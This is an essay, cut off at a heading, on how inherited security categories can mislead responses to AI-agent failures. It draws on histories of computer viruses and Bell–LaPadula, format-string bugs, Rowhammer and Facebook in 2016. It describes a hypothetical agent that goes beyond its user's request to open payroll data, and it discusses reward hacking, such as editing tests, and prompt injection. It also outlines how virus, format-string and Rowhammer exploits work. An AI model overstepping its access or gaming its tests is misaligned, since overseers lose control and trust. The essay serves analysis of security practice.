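# When Analogies to Earlier Security Eras Mislead Thinking About AI Risk

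## What a security category assumes, and how an analogy carries it over

Computer security has names for many of the ways a system can fail, such as injection, sandbox escape and insider threat, and most of these names come with a customary defence. Companies now let AI systems operate computers for them, and security teams use the same names for these systems' failures. Some of the names fit, and their defences work. Others come from cases in which a person meant harm, and a team that applies them to AI can spend its time looking for a culprit who does not exist.

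Suppose a company's logs show that a marketing employee's account opened the payroll file overnight. Company rules forbid this, but someone had set the file's permissions too loosely to prevent it. Three different events could have left the same log entry. A thief may have bought the employee's password and logged in. A bug may have caused a backup program to copy an extra folder. Or the employee may have asked an AI agent to draft next year's budget before morning, and the agent searched the shared folders until it found the salary figures it needed.

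An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on computers and services as well as write text. A security team thinking about the payroll file would start with a threat model, a statement of what the team protects, from whom, and what it assumes that party can do. The loose settings are a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone get round a system's rules. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability. A taxonomy is an agreed list of categories for sorting threats, faults or incidents.

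All of this suits the thief. It suits the agent less well, because "from whom" has no obvious answer when the company installed the agent itself and the employee really did want a budget. AI researchers have other terms for this territory. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intended. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers of the task did not intend, as when an agent that must make a program pass its tests edits the tests. One night's log would not settle whether the budget agent shows either. Its act does fall under a broader heading, model-originated misbehaviour, which is harmful or unauthorised action that comes from a model's own learned tendencies with no attacker directing it. (If a stranger had planted an instruction in one of the shared documents and the agent had followed it, that would be prompt injection,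 and there would be an attacker after all.)

### What follows once an incident has a name

Staff use a taxonomy to decide how to respond to incidents as well as to file them. When a payroll alert comes in, whoever is on duty has to pick a category for the ticket, and that choice determines most of what happens next.

If the ticket is labeled "compromised account", the team pulls login times and network addresses, phones the employee, forces a new password, checks other machines for traces of the same intruder, and closes the case once the intruder is out. If it is labeled "software fault", it goes to the engineers who maintain the backup program. They ask for version numbers and error reports, release a corrected version, and close the case when the fault stops recurring.

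If investigators file the agent's night of work under "compromised account", they search for an intruder. The login came from the employee's own laptop, and the employee changes the password and signs the agent back in the next morning. The search finds nobody, which this category treats as a good result, so the ticket is closed as a false alarm. Nobody has kept the instruction the employee typed, the text the agent produced as it worked, or the list of other folders it tried, though these records would help someone judge whether the agent will do the same thing next week. Filing the incident under "software fault" is little better. Engineers look for a faulty line of code, but there may not be one, because the behaviour comes from the model's training. It may also not appear on a second run, so they close the ticket as "could not reproduce".

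The error is also self-reinforcing. At the end of the year someone counts the tickets, finds none about agents exceeding their instructions, and sees no reason to add a category. In this way an inherited framing, a classification people made for an earlier problem and kept for a new one, can outlast the evidence against it. Industry threat lists for AI agents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

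### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Filing the agent under "compromised account" amounts to an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines such an argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two systems and concludes that they are alike in some further respect. The familiar case is the source and the new one is the target. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner, the two cases share a system of relations, and Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) adds that people then project inferences from one case to the other. For example, a burglar and a hacker have few features in common, but both threaten something that a guard protects, so advice about locks and alarms seems to apply to both.

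In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the features that the two cases share, and the negative analogy consists of the features known to differ. The neutral analogy consists of the features nobody has checked yet, and predictions come from these. The positive analogy between the thief and the budget agent is substantial. Both used a valid login, opened a file outside the account's proper business, and left the same log entry. The negative analogy is that the thief is an outsider with his own plans for the data, while the agent was working on a job the employee had set. The neutral analogy includes whether a new password would stop the agent, whether it would look for another route, and whether it would hide what it had done.

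Counting shared properties does not settle any of these. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* makes the general point that two objects can share many properties without this supporting the claim that they share a further one, unless there are additional premises. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha set out what those premises must establish: a known connection in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, and no known difference in the target that would break that connection.

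Changing the password stops the thief because his access depends on a secret that he stole and cannot easily steal again. The remedy does not carry over to the agent, because its user gives it the new password. The thief and the agent both use a valid login and leave matching log entries, but these similarities do not affect whether changing the password works.

"Tighten the settings on the payroll file" comes from the same analogy and passes Bartha's test. It works on the thief because the computer checks an account's permissions before opening a file, regardless of who or what is using the account. The same check applies to the agent and the backup program. The underlying rule, which security people call least privilege, is to give each component only the access its task requires. Tightening the settings closes one route to the salaries, but the agent might still look for them somewhere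 else. A single comparison can therefore carry over one defence that works and another that does nothing, so an overall verdict on whether agents are "like" intruders would not help the person handling the ticket.

### Whether a label changes what people decide

Hesse and Bartha describe how people should use analogies. Psychologists have tested how people actually use them, mostly on questions of crime and foreign policy, and the results are more mixed than in popular accounts.

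One reason to expect an effect is that people fill in the rest of a pattern once they recognise it. In an example from the review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), a woman goes to a restaurant, sends back an overcooked burger and later leaves in a hurry. Readers assume that she saw a menu and had a bill to pay, though the story mentions neither. They don't assume this if the story opens at a friend's barbecue. People also fill in roles. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, found that comparing the 1991 Gulf crisis to the Second World War led people to build a coherent set of matching roles for the participants. Similarly, when staff label an incident an attack, the label implies an attacker, and someone will try to assign that role.

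Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) tested whether irrelevant resemblances can affect judgement. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. He then gave 42 political science students a made-up international crisis with incidental reminders of a past one, such as the Second World War or Vietnam. The reminders influenced what the students recommended, although they had no bearing on the merits of any response. These samples are very small by current standards.

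In one of the best-known experiments on metaphor, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a paragraph on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but both versions gave the same crime figures. Asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group, where more people proposed social reform. Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, while most cited the statistics.

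In further experiments, the gap was much the same, 71% against 54%, when the two texts differed by a single word. There was no gap when people only gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a text without either word, so the word had to describe the crime problem to matter. In the experiment closest to incident response, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people which of four subjects they would look into before giving advice. In the "beast" group, 40% chose the police or the prisons, against 22% in the "virus" group. Putting the metaphor in the last sentence instead of the first removed this effect. A ticket's category also tends to come early, before anyone has gathered much evidence.

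They also retell a case from the criminal justice scholar Kelling, in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police held back information that could have prevented some of the attacks because they wanted to use it to trap him. Kelling thinks they were so absorbed in the role of hunters that they neglected to warn the people at risk. This is one scholar's interpretation of one case, but it shows how an inherited role could lead to harm outside a questionnaire.

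*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor used for crime still had an effect when people chose from a list of ready-made policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) repeated the list version four times, once in Dutch and three times in English, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. It added a neutral text that called crime simply "a problem", and the first two experiments measured people's preferences both before and after the reading. In those two, reading about crime pushed people towards enforcement whichever text they got. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, the average preferences on a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement) were 1.05 for the text describing crime as a beast, 1.09 for the virus text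 and 1.10 for the neutral text. The three smaller experiments could easily have missed a small effect, so the fourth was made much larger.

The reply depended on rescoring one answer, "neighborhood watch" programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, asked 242 new people to rate the option from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). The average was 37, compared with 59 from a group in 2011. When they counted the answer as reform and pooled their own new data with part of the large 2014 experiment, they found a gap in the predicted direction, with 34.0% of the "beast" readers choosing enforcement against 29.6% of the "virus" readers. Rescoring an answer after a null result invites suspicion, but they also ran an experiment without the disputed option, in which 521 people chose between street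 patrols and school reform. In that experiment, 61.0% of the "beast" group and 53.4% of the "virus" group chose patrols.

That is a gap of under eight points. The 2011 paper had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in this later experiment the parties were 22 points apart. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) repeated the original open-ended version with 115 participants, and its evidence is no stronger. It found the effect on a one-tailed test, after leaving out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When the answers were scored the original way, the difference was not significant.

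Larger bodies of evidence suggest that framing affects what people believe, and that it does so least when it changes only a word. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants and found that metaphorical frames shifted political beliefs and attitudes. The shift was larger when the metaphor shaped the logic of the whole message than when it shaped only the wording. Election coverage that is all about who is ahead is an example of the first kind. A security category is probably closer to that kind, since it comes with a routine as well as a name. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, belief that he had chosen the best strategy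 was 7.4 percentage points higher than when he gave no analogy. Other rational justifications were just as persuasive.

None of these experiments used security staff, who know their subject far better than a student knows Addison. The psychology makes it plausible that a label shifts a judgement by a few points, but it doesn't support much more than that. The ticket is a stronger reason for concern, because if the form has no field for the agent's instructions, they won't be recorded, whether or not the analogy influences the person filling it in.

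### Four questions for a borrowed category

Bartha's test and the payroll ticket together suggest what to ask of any security category that someone applies to a new kind of failure.

1. What did the old category assume? Usually this is something nobody wrote down, because every case at the time met it.
2. Does the new case meet the assumption? The answer can be "sometimes". An agent that follows planted text has an attacker behind it, and the same agent on another night does not.
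3. Does the response that the category calls for still work? This needs its own answer, because a defence can outlive the assumption it came with, as file permissions do.
4. What does the category leave unrecorded? This is the hardest to answer while the category is in use, since the evidence would be in records that nobody kept. It gets easier with older cases, where later investigators have had time to find out what the people on the spot were not looking for.

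## Computer viruses and the rules built to keep secrets

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes what two Air Force units needed. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service, but it occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted uncleared staff to use the same mainframe. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data. The danger they all had in mind was that a secret would reach someone not cleared to see it.

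### No reading up, no writing down

The Air Force paid for research at MITRE, a non-profit contractor. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical model there, built on precise notions of "security" and "compromise". Compromise meant unauthorised disclosure. In the finished model every file has a secrecy level, and a running program takes its level from the user it works for. Writing L for the level, there are two rules:

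- A program may read a file only if L(file) ≤ L(program). This is "no reading up".
- A program may write to a file only if L(program) ≤ L(file). This is "no writing down".

Any filing clerk would enforce the ban on reading up. The ban on writing down exists because of Trojan horses, which are useful programs with hidden harmful instructions. Suppose a general runs a calendar program that secretly copies a Top Secret file into one that anybody can read. The general is entitled to read both files, so the reading rule doesn't prevent this. The writing rule does, because a program running at Top Secret can't write to anything lower. So the model did guard against hostile programs, but only against their leaking secrets.

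The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, turned this research into grades for commercial products, from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection). Systems graded B or higher had to label their data and enforce access rules based on the labels. The higher grades mostly required better evidence that the enforcement worked. The Orange Book also required designers to protect the labels and the enforcement code from unauthorised changes. Users could set permissions on their own files, but no mandatory rule limited whose programs a cleared user could run.

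### How an infection climbs

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose Ana has no clearance, Ben is cleared for Secret and Carol for Top Secret, and all three use a machine that enforces both rules.

1. Ana writes a program that sorts mailing lists and puts a virus at the front of it. She saves it as an unclassified file, which is her own level.
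2. Ben, logged in at Secret, runs Ana's program. To run it the computer has to read its instructions, and the rules allow reading down.
3. The program now has Ben's access. The virus looks for another program that Ben can change, finds his report formatter, and copies itself in. This is a Secret program writing to a Secret file, which the rules also allow.
4. Carol, logged in at Top Secret, runs Ben's formatter, and the virus copies itself into one of her programs in the same way.
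5. On a date that Ana chose, the virus starts deleting Carol's files.

The computer checked each of these accesses, and all of them passed. No secret reached Ana, so by the model's definition there was no compromise. Her lack of clearance even helped her, because anyone can read an unclassified program, whereas a virus that Carol wrote at Top Secret could reach only people at her own level. Cohen pointed out an odd consequence of these rules, which is that the programmers whose programs the most people can run, and who are in effect the most trusted, have to work at the lowest level.

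### Cohen's experiments

Fred Cohen thought of the virus on 3 November 1983 as an experiment for a weekly security seminar, and Len Adleman named it. According to *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), the first one took eight hours of expert work on a VAX 11/750 computer running the Unix operating system. Cohen hid it in a new program called vd, which drew diagrams of file structures, and offered vd to users on the system's bulletin board.

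With the administrators' permission, Cohen ran five trials. He carried out each infection by hand, did no damage, and disinfected the files afterwards. In all five he gained every right on the system in under an hour, and even people who knew about the attack were infected. The fastest trial took less than five minutes, and the average was under 30 minutes.

That VAX didn't enforce the military rules, so its takeover times are weak evidence about a machine that does. The relevant test took place in July 1984 on a Univac 1108 running a system based on Bell–LaPadula. The programmer had never used an 1108, and his helper hadn't used one in five years. The virus made its first infection after 18 hours of work at the machine. After 26 hours, Cohen demonstrated it to about ten people, and it moved from one security level to a higher one without exploiting any bug. Each infection took about 20 seconds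 because nobody had tried to make it fast. The machine was set aside for the test, and Cohen reports no time to full control. The experiment therefore shows that a virus could reach a higher security level on a real system, but not how quickly it would do so on a busy one.

After the Unix results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system, including a plan to add logging that could have tracked viruses. Cohen also wanted to test three other systems, and programmers wrote prototype viruses for them in 6, 20 and 30 hours, but after several months of negotiation he was refused permission. The security officer would not read any proposals, and administrators refused to release even sanitised logs for study elsewhere. Cohen called this a "fear reaction". His account is one-sided, and a manager could have good reasons not to want a virus on a shared machine, but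 it is harder to see the danger in releasing old, sanitised logs.

### Rules about who may change what

Kenneth Biba had already described a defence against this kind of spread in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He wrote that people had so far taken "security" to mean control over who sees information, and he wanted to add control over who changes it, which he called integrity. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless applications need to read it, but a malicious change could wreck military logistics in an emergency. No single secrecy level suits it, because a level low enough for everyone to read it also lets too many people change it.

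Biba considered several policies and recommended one that turns the secrecy rules upside down. Each file and each program gets an integrity level, I:

- A program may read a file only if I(program) ≤ I(file).
- A program may write to a file only if I(file) ≤ I(program).

Suppose a program reads file 1 and then writes to file 2. Because it read file 1, its integrity level is no higher than file 1's. Because it wrote to file 2, file 2's level is no higher than its own. So file 2's level is no higher than file 1's, and the same argument applies to every further step. If Carol's programs have a higher integrity level than Ana's, Ana's virus can't reach them, no matter how many people pass it along. Biba was thinking of Trojan horses, but his proof also covers programs that copy themselves.

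If a site enforces both sets of rules and uses the same ranking for secrecy and integrity, a program can read and write only files at its own level. This stops viruses from crossing between levels, but as Cohen noted, it also means that nobody can write a program for use throughout the system. A site could rank integrity separately, so that an unclassified program could still be highly trusted, but then someone would have to vet each program before giving it a high integrity rank.

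A perfect virus detector could not take over the job either. Cohen showed that for any proposed detector, someone can write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". Any result the detector gives for that program is therefore wrong.

In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, took a different approach to integrity in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses usually worry more about fraud and error than about disclosure, and that the Orange Book's mechanisms were not enough for businesses. They based their model on bookkeeping, where staff may change the accounts only through approved procedures, and the person who orders goods should not also approve the payment. On a computer, a list specifies which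 user may run which approved program on which data, and whoever approves a program may not run it.

Biba's rules would let a trusted clerk alter a balance directly if his integrity level was high enough, whereas Clark and Wilson's would require him to go through an approved program. Two years later, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989), published by the US standards institute, collected the results of a meeting on integrity alone.

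### Why the remedy waited

Biba described the general threat that viruses pose six years before Cohen's first virus, at the same organisation that produced the Bell–LaPadula model and for the same Air Force customer. The dates don't fit very well with the idea that a preoccupation with secrets stopped the military from recognising viruses. Developers were slow to adopt defences, however, and Cohen wrote that nearly every "secure" system under development relied on Bell–LaPadula or similar rules alone.

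Some evidence suggests that the framing mattered. Defense Department policy already called for controls that would guarantee the integrity of data, but according to Biba's MITRE report, people had interpreted those controls as being about disclosure. The Orange Book has a chapter on covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak data, for instance by varying how it uses the machine so that another program notices the delays. The chapter weighs the drawbacks of closing these channels against the risk of leaving them open. It treats a leak of more than 100 bits per second as high and one of less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. There is no matching chapter on programs that carry damage upwards. If the writers had considered integrity rules and decided the drawbacks were too great, they would probably have explained why in such a chapter. More likely, they thought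 the problem was outside their subject. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's architects, likewise describes the book's aim as graded protection of sensitive information.

But the customer, the Data Service Center, also wanted Top Secret analysts to run programs written by people with only Secret clearance, which is the route the virus takes from Ben to Carol. Biba expected a person's clearance to limit their integrity level as well. Under his rules, the analysts would have to either do without the programs or run them at a lower integrity level, where they couldn't change anything more trusted. He admitted that some sites might find the policy "too cumbersome for practical use". His fallback was to drop the restriction on reading, but this gave up the protection against Trojan horses.

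Biba also had problems with funding and timing. He wrote for a planned secure version of Multics, a large time-sharing system. Lipner recounts that the funding had collapsed and the project had been cancelled by 1976, before the report's date of April 1977. The Pentagon then moved from building its own secure systems to grading commercial ones, which computer makers disliked less. They were unlikely to welcome a rule that broke ordinary sharing between users.

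Lost usefulness seems the best explanation for why so few systems adopted Biba's rules. The emphasis on secrecy better explains why the Orange Book did not even discuss the trade-off. Ignorance is a poor explanation after 1984, because *Computer Virus Infections*, a since-declassified article in the National Security Agency's in-house journal, repeated Cohen's results, and the centre that graded products was part of that agency. Yet the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which reissued the Orange Book as a formal standard 17 months after the Univac test, still emphasised secrecy.

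It is also hard to name an outbreak that the omission caused. The viruses that spread widely in the later 1980s mostly infected personal computers, which enforced neither the secrecy rules nor Biba's, so a better Orange Book would not have protected those machines.

### What the secrecy rules took for granted

The secrecy rules do better on the four questions than the story of delay suggests. They assumed, without saying so, that a hostile program does harm by passing information to someone who shouldn't have it. That is true of a virus that steals Carol's files but not of one that deletes them. The ban on writing down still works against theft, because an infected program running at Top Secret can't put her files where Ana can read them, except through a covert channel. The military had good reason to keep the rule, but it also needed another to deal with viruses that delete files.

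The records were a bigger problem. The Department of Defense wanted logs that traced each action to the person who took it, or to the person on whose behalf a program took it. Such logs are sensible for investigating a leak, but with a virus they lead to the victims, because they show Ben changing his own formatter and Carol deleting her own files. Cohen looked at several systems and found that none recorded who owned a program that someone else ran, so an investigator could not have traced the virus back to Ana from the logs.

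In August 1984 Cohen finally got permission to measure sharing on a VAX running Unix. A few users accounted for most of it, and some of their names surprised the main administrator. Administrators tended to try new programs from the bulletin board as soon as they appeared, using the same accounts that held commonly used system files. A virus in one of those programs could reach the system files within minutes. Cohen suggested that administrators use separate accounts for their everyday work.

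## Software and memory faults first treated as reliability problems

The Orange Book dealt with attackers throughout, though mainly those who wanted secrets. Engineers first treated format-string bugs (mistakes in how programs print text) and Rowhammer (a weakness in memory chips) as quality problems, and they knew about both faults before anyone published a way to take over a computer with them.

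### A crash in the C shell

In the late 1980s, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin logged in from home during a storm, and rain on the phone line added stray characters to his commands. To his surprise, they crashed standard programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) turned the accident into an experiment. A computing journal published the study in 1990.

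Researchers wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of Unix. Most utilities received streams of 1,000 to 100,000 characters, some of which included unprintable characters. The researchers counted a utility as failing if it crashed or hung, but did not check whether its output was correct. They tested only one utility on one of the systems. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed. The lowest of these rates, 12 of 49, was on IBM's AIX, a commercially tested product.

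One of the crashes was in csh, a shell (the program that reads a user's typed commands). The random stream contained the characters `!o%8f`, which tell csh to repeat the last command that began with "o%8f". There was no such command, so csh passed the error message "o%8f: Event not found." to printf, C's standard printing function. But printf treats its first argument as a template, in which a percent sign marks a gap to fill. It interpreted "%8f" as a gap for a number eight characters wide and looked for a number that csh had not supplied, so csh crashed.

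Miller and colleagues listed the csh crash under "interaction effects" and recommended a simpler printing function that doesn't use templates. The Internet worm of 1988 had got into computers by sending a program more text than it had room for. Miller and colleagues warned that similar overflows in their own results could be security holes, but they gave no such warning about the csh crash.

### From a crash to a takeover

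Cowan, Barringer and colleagues (2001) explain in *FormatGuard* that the code `%n` in a template makes printf write the number of characters it has printed so far into memory. Someone who controls the template can use this to change a program's memory, and with enough care can choose both where to write and what value. Programmers often gave outsiders that control by writing `printf(str)` as shorthand for `printf("%s", str)`. The two print the same thing unless the text contains a percent sign, and most people assumed the shorthand was safe.

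While checking the code of ProFTPD, a file server, Tymm Twillman found that a format string error, a kind of fault first treated as a reliability problem, could be exploited by an attacker. He sent a fix to the security mailing list Bugtraq in *proftpd 1.2.0pre6 patch* (1999) but held back the exploit to give people time to install the fix. The problem became widely known only in June 2000, when exploits appeared for another file server, wu-ftpd. The CERT Coordination Center's *Format string input validation error in wu-ftpd site_exec() function* (2000) traced that flaw back to 1993 and confirmed that intruders were using it.

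Three days after the wu-ftpd flaw became public, Moore (2000) told Bugtraq that programs had the same flaw in how they logged failed logins, calling it a "seemingly-unknown security issue". In September Chris Evans reported on the same list that a trivial, almost automated search had turned up serious bugs of this kind. Yet in March 2001 the hacker scut (2001) wrote, in a table in *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, that people considered overflows a "security threat" and format strings a "programming bug".

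Twillman's patch came about ten years after the csh crash, but the reliability label explains only part of the gap. The Wisconsin team already had security in mind but seem not to have realized that a template could write to memory as well as crash a program. The label probably did affect how much attention a bug received. In the team's survey of Unix users in their department, all but one respondent had found bugs they never reported, and about two-thirds of these bugs were serious. One user had the impression that nobody would look at a report "unless its a security hole in mail or something".

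### Memory that changes when nobody writes to it

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. To read a row, the chip opens it by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. In a fault called Rowhammer, a program makes the chip open and close the same row so often between refreshes that some cells in neighbouring rows leak faster and flip from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1.

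Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that memory cells could disturb each other. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) report in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that manufacturers responded by isolating cells better and testing chips after production to weed out bad ones. This was ordinary quality control. But cells kept getting smaller and closer together, and by 2012 Intel was filing patent applications about "row hammer".

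Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive case, opening a row 139,000 times was enough to cause an error. A row can open and close about every 50 nanoseconds, so it can be opened more than a million times between refreshes. Ordinary programs rarely open a row that often, because the processor keeps copies of recently used data and reads those instead.

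The team's program alternated between two addresses in different rows and cleared the processor's cached copies each time. It needed no special privileges and flipped thousands of bits on each of three Intel processors and a few dozen on an AMD one. In a control version that read only one address, the row stayed open and no bits flipped. The team warned that someone could probably turn the program into an attack that took over a computer, but left this to others.

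Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, saw flipped bits on 15 of 29 laptops, a sample they called too small to be representative. They built two working attacks that exploited flipped bits. One escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox that limited what the code inside it could reach. Native Client checked a program's instructions before running them, on the assumption that they would not change afterwards. A flipped bit could turn an instruction that had passed the check into an unsafe one.

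Their other attack broke the separation between programs on Linux. The operating system keeps page tables, which list the parts of physical memory that each program may use. The attacking program searched for a cell that flipped in a useful position. It then released the memory containing that cell, made the system fill most of the remaining memory with page tables, and hammered the cell again. With luck, the flip made an entry in one of the program's page tables point to another of its page tables. The program could then edit its own permissions and reach all of the computer's memory.

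### Random faults and sought-out faults

People usually judge a random fault by how often it occurs. If a fault has probability p of occurring on a given day and costs c each time, the expected loss is p × c per day, which a manufacturer can compare with the price of a fix. This works for random causes, such as rain on a phone line. It fails when someone can seek the fault out, because they choose the conditions and can keep trying. The manufacturer then needs to know what the worst outcome is and how much effort it takes to reach it.

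The Wisconsin study gives a small example of how deliberate input differs from random input. After random characters crashed csh, the testers worked out why and typed a string designed to make it print a number 888,888,888 characters wide. Most versions of csh hung, printing spaces. Someone who understands formatting templates can write an attack that needs 20 exact characters, whereas random typing from 95 printable characters would produce it less than once in 10³⁹ tries.

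Software can pass random tests because the inputs never reach its flaws. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated an earlier random-testing study in 1995 for *Fuzz Revisited* and could not crash any of the network services they tested. The flaw in the FTP server wu-ftpd was already two years old, but to use it, an attacker had to log in and send one particular command, which random characters are very unlikely to do.

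Mutlu and Kim (2019), in *RowHammer*, stress that Rowhammer errors are "predictably repeatable", even though they look random from the outside. A cell that has flipped once will probably flip again, so an attacker can find vulnerable cells before attacking. Seaborn and Dullien tested one laptop before and after a manufacturer's update that they guessed had increased the refresh rate. A bit flipped in less than five minutes before the update and in almost 40 minutes after it. That would be a large improvement in reliability, but it only makes an attacker wait longer.

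Kim and colleagues proposed a defence that accounts for the worst case. Each time a row closes, the computer refreshes a neighbouring row with some small probability. If that probability is 0.001 for a given neighbour, the chance that 139,000 openings pass without that neighbour being refreshed is 0.999^139,000, or less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. The attacker can't improve these odds by timing the attack. Mutlu and Kim put the slowdown at under 0.75%.

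However, the margin depends on the chip. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) reports that bits in some newer chips flip after about 10,000 row openings. At the same refresh probability, each attempt would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through without a refresh, and an attacker could make more than a thousand attempts a second. The refresh probability would have to be raised, which would increase the slowdown.

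Something can seek out a fault without being malicious or even human. A model in training can find errors in its tests, so engineers who dismiss reward hacking as test noise may be making a mistake similar to treating software and memory faults only as reliability problems.

### Most crashes are only crashes

An engineer could reasonably reply that treating every fault as a threat is impractical. Many of the Wisconsin failures look harmless to security. One utility, for example, counted its arithmetic errors but didn't correct them, so it repeated the same calculation forever. Even the csh crash usually posed no security risk, because a shell normally runs with the access of the person typing, who would gain nothing by taking it over. In contrast, wu-ftpd accepted text from strangers and could act with an administrator's full powers.

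After the panic over format-string bugs in 2000, some of these bugs also turned out not to be security holes. Frasunek (2001), in *wuftpd 2.6.1*, found two more in the corrected version of wu-ftpd, called them "non-exploitable", and presented them as an example of bad coding.

Defences against the whole class of bugs also had drawbacks. Removing `%n` from C would have broken programs that relied on it. Cowan and colleagues instead built a tool that compares the number of gaps in a template with the number of values supplied, and stops the program if there are too many gaps. It blocked six of the eight real attacks they tried. But about 70 of the roughly 500 software packages they compiled needed changes first, compared with two for their earlier defence against overflows. The tool also failed to protect wu-ftpd, which had its own printing functions.

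The most practical remedy for Rowhammer on machines already in use was to refresh all of their memory more often, which slows the machines and uses more energy. Mutlu writes that every known solution involves a trade-off.

These costs are a good reason to sort faults before spending money on them, but the sorting can't rely on how many individual failures are harmless. The sandbox attack could use only 13% of the possible bit flips in the code it targeted. It checked each flip and kept hammering if the result was useless, so the other 87% only delayed the attacker. For software, two better criteria are whether an outsider can choose the input and whether the program has access that the outsider lacks. By those criteria, wu-ftpd would have ranked well ahead of csh.

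### What a failure rate leaves out

People who treated these faults as reliability problems assumed that nobody was choosing the conditions that triggered them. That was true when line noise from a storm crashed programs in Wisconsin, and it is still true of most crashes. It was false for wu-ftpd as soon as strangers could send it format strings, and for shared computers as soon as one user could corrupt another's memory by repeatedly accessing the memory next to it.

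The usual reliability fixes worked better for software than for memory. Replacing `printf(str)` with `printf("%s", str)` fixes both the crash and the security hole, so a programmer who cared only about reliability would still have made the program safe. Memory manufacturers shipped vulnerable modules despite isolation and screening. They later added a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows and described their new DDR4 chips as free of Rowhammer. Mutlu recounts that researchers disproved this in 2020 by hammering many rows at once.

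It is hard to say how much classifying Rowhammer as a reliability problem delayed work on it. Manufacturers were already writing defences into a new memory standard before the 2015 attacks, and Seaborn and Dullien say only that manufacturers "may" have seen it as a reliability problem. Security researchers had less excuse for surprise, because a 2003 paper had already shown how to use random bit flips to escape from a Java virtual machine, another kind of isolated environment.

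Treating these faults as reliability problems also left gaps in the records. A crash report can include the input that caused the crash but not who else could have supplied it, and a memory chip's error rate does not show whether the same cells fail each time. Manufacturers published little about which chips were vulnerable or what defences they contained. When a laptop showed no flipped bits, Seaborn and Dullien could not tell whether it had a working defence, had older and sturdier memory, or needed a longer test.

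## Facebook in 2016: looking for hackers and missing propaganda

Unlike the engineers who treated format-string bugs and Rowhammer as quality problems, Facebook's security staff routinely thought about attackers. In 2016 they were already tracking Russian military intelligence on the site, and they caught some of its activity. But they missed a separate Russian propaganda operation that ran on Facebook for more than two years and didn't need to hack anyone.

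### What the security team was for

Alex Stamos, who became Facebook's chief security officer in 2015, later described two sides of the job to the Hoover Institution. The traditional side was stopping people who broke into the company's network or used flaws in its products to steal data or money. The other side was working out how people could misuse the products, which he called "much more open-ended".

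Traditional security work alone could keep a team busy. By Stamos's account, Facebook caught between half a million and a million logins a day from people using someone else's correct username and password. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017) lists the usual concerns as account hacking, malware (hostile software), spam and financial scams. These problems tend to leave signs. The owner of a stolen account complains, malware leaves code behind, and a spammer has to post in bulk to make money.

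Facebook also banned fake accounts, because it required people to use the names they were known by. In October 2016 it disabled about 5.8 million fake accounts in the United States. But Facebook's general counsel conceded that the automated tools did not yet make use of what the company had learned about fake accounts devoted to politics or social causes (Stretch, 2017, *Hearing Before the United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*).

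### What it found, and what it missed

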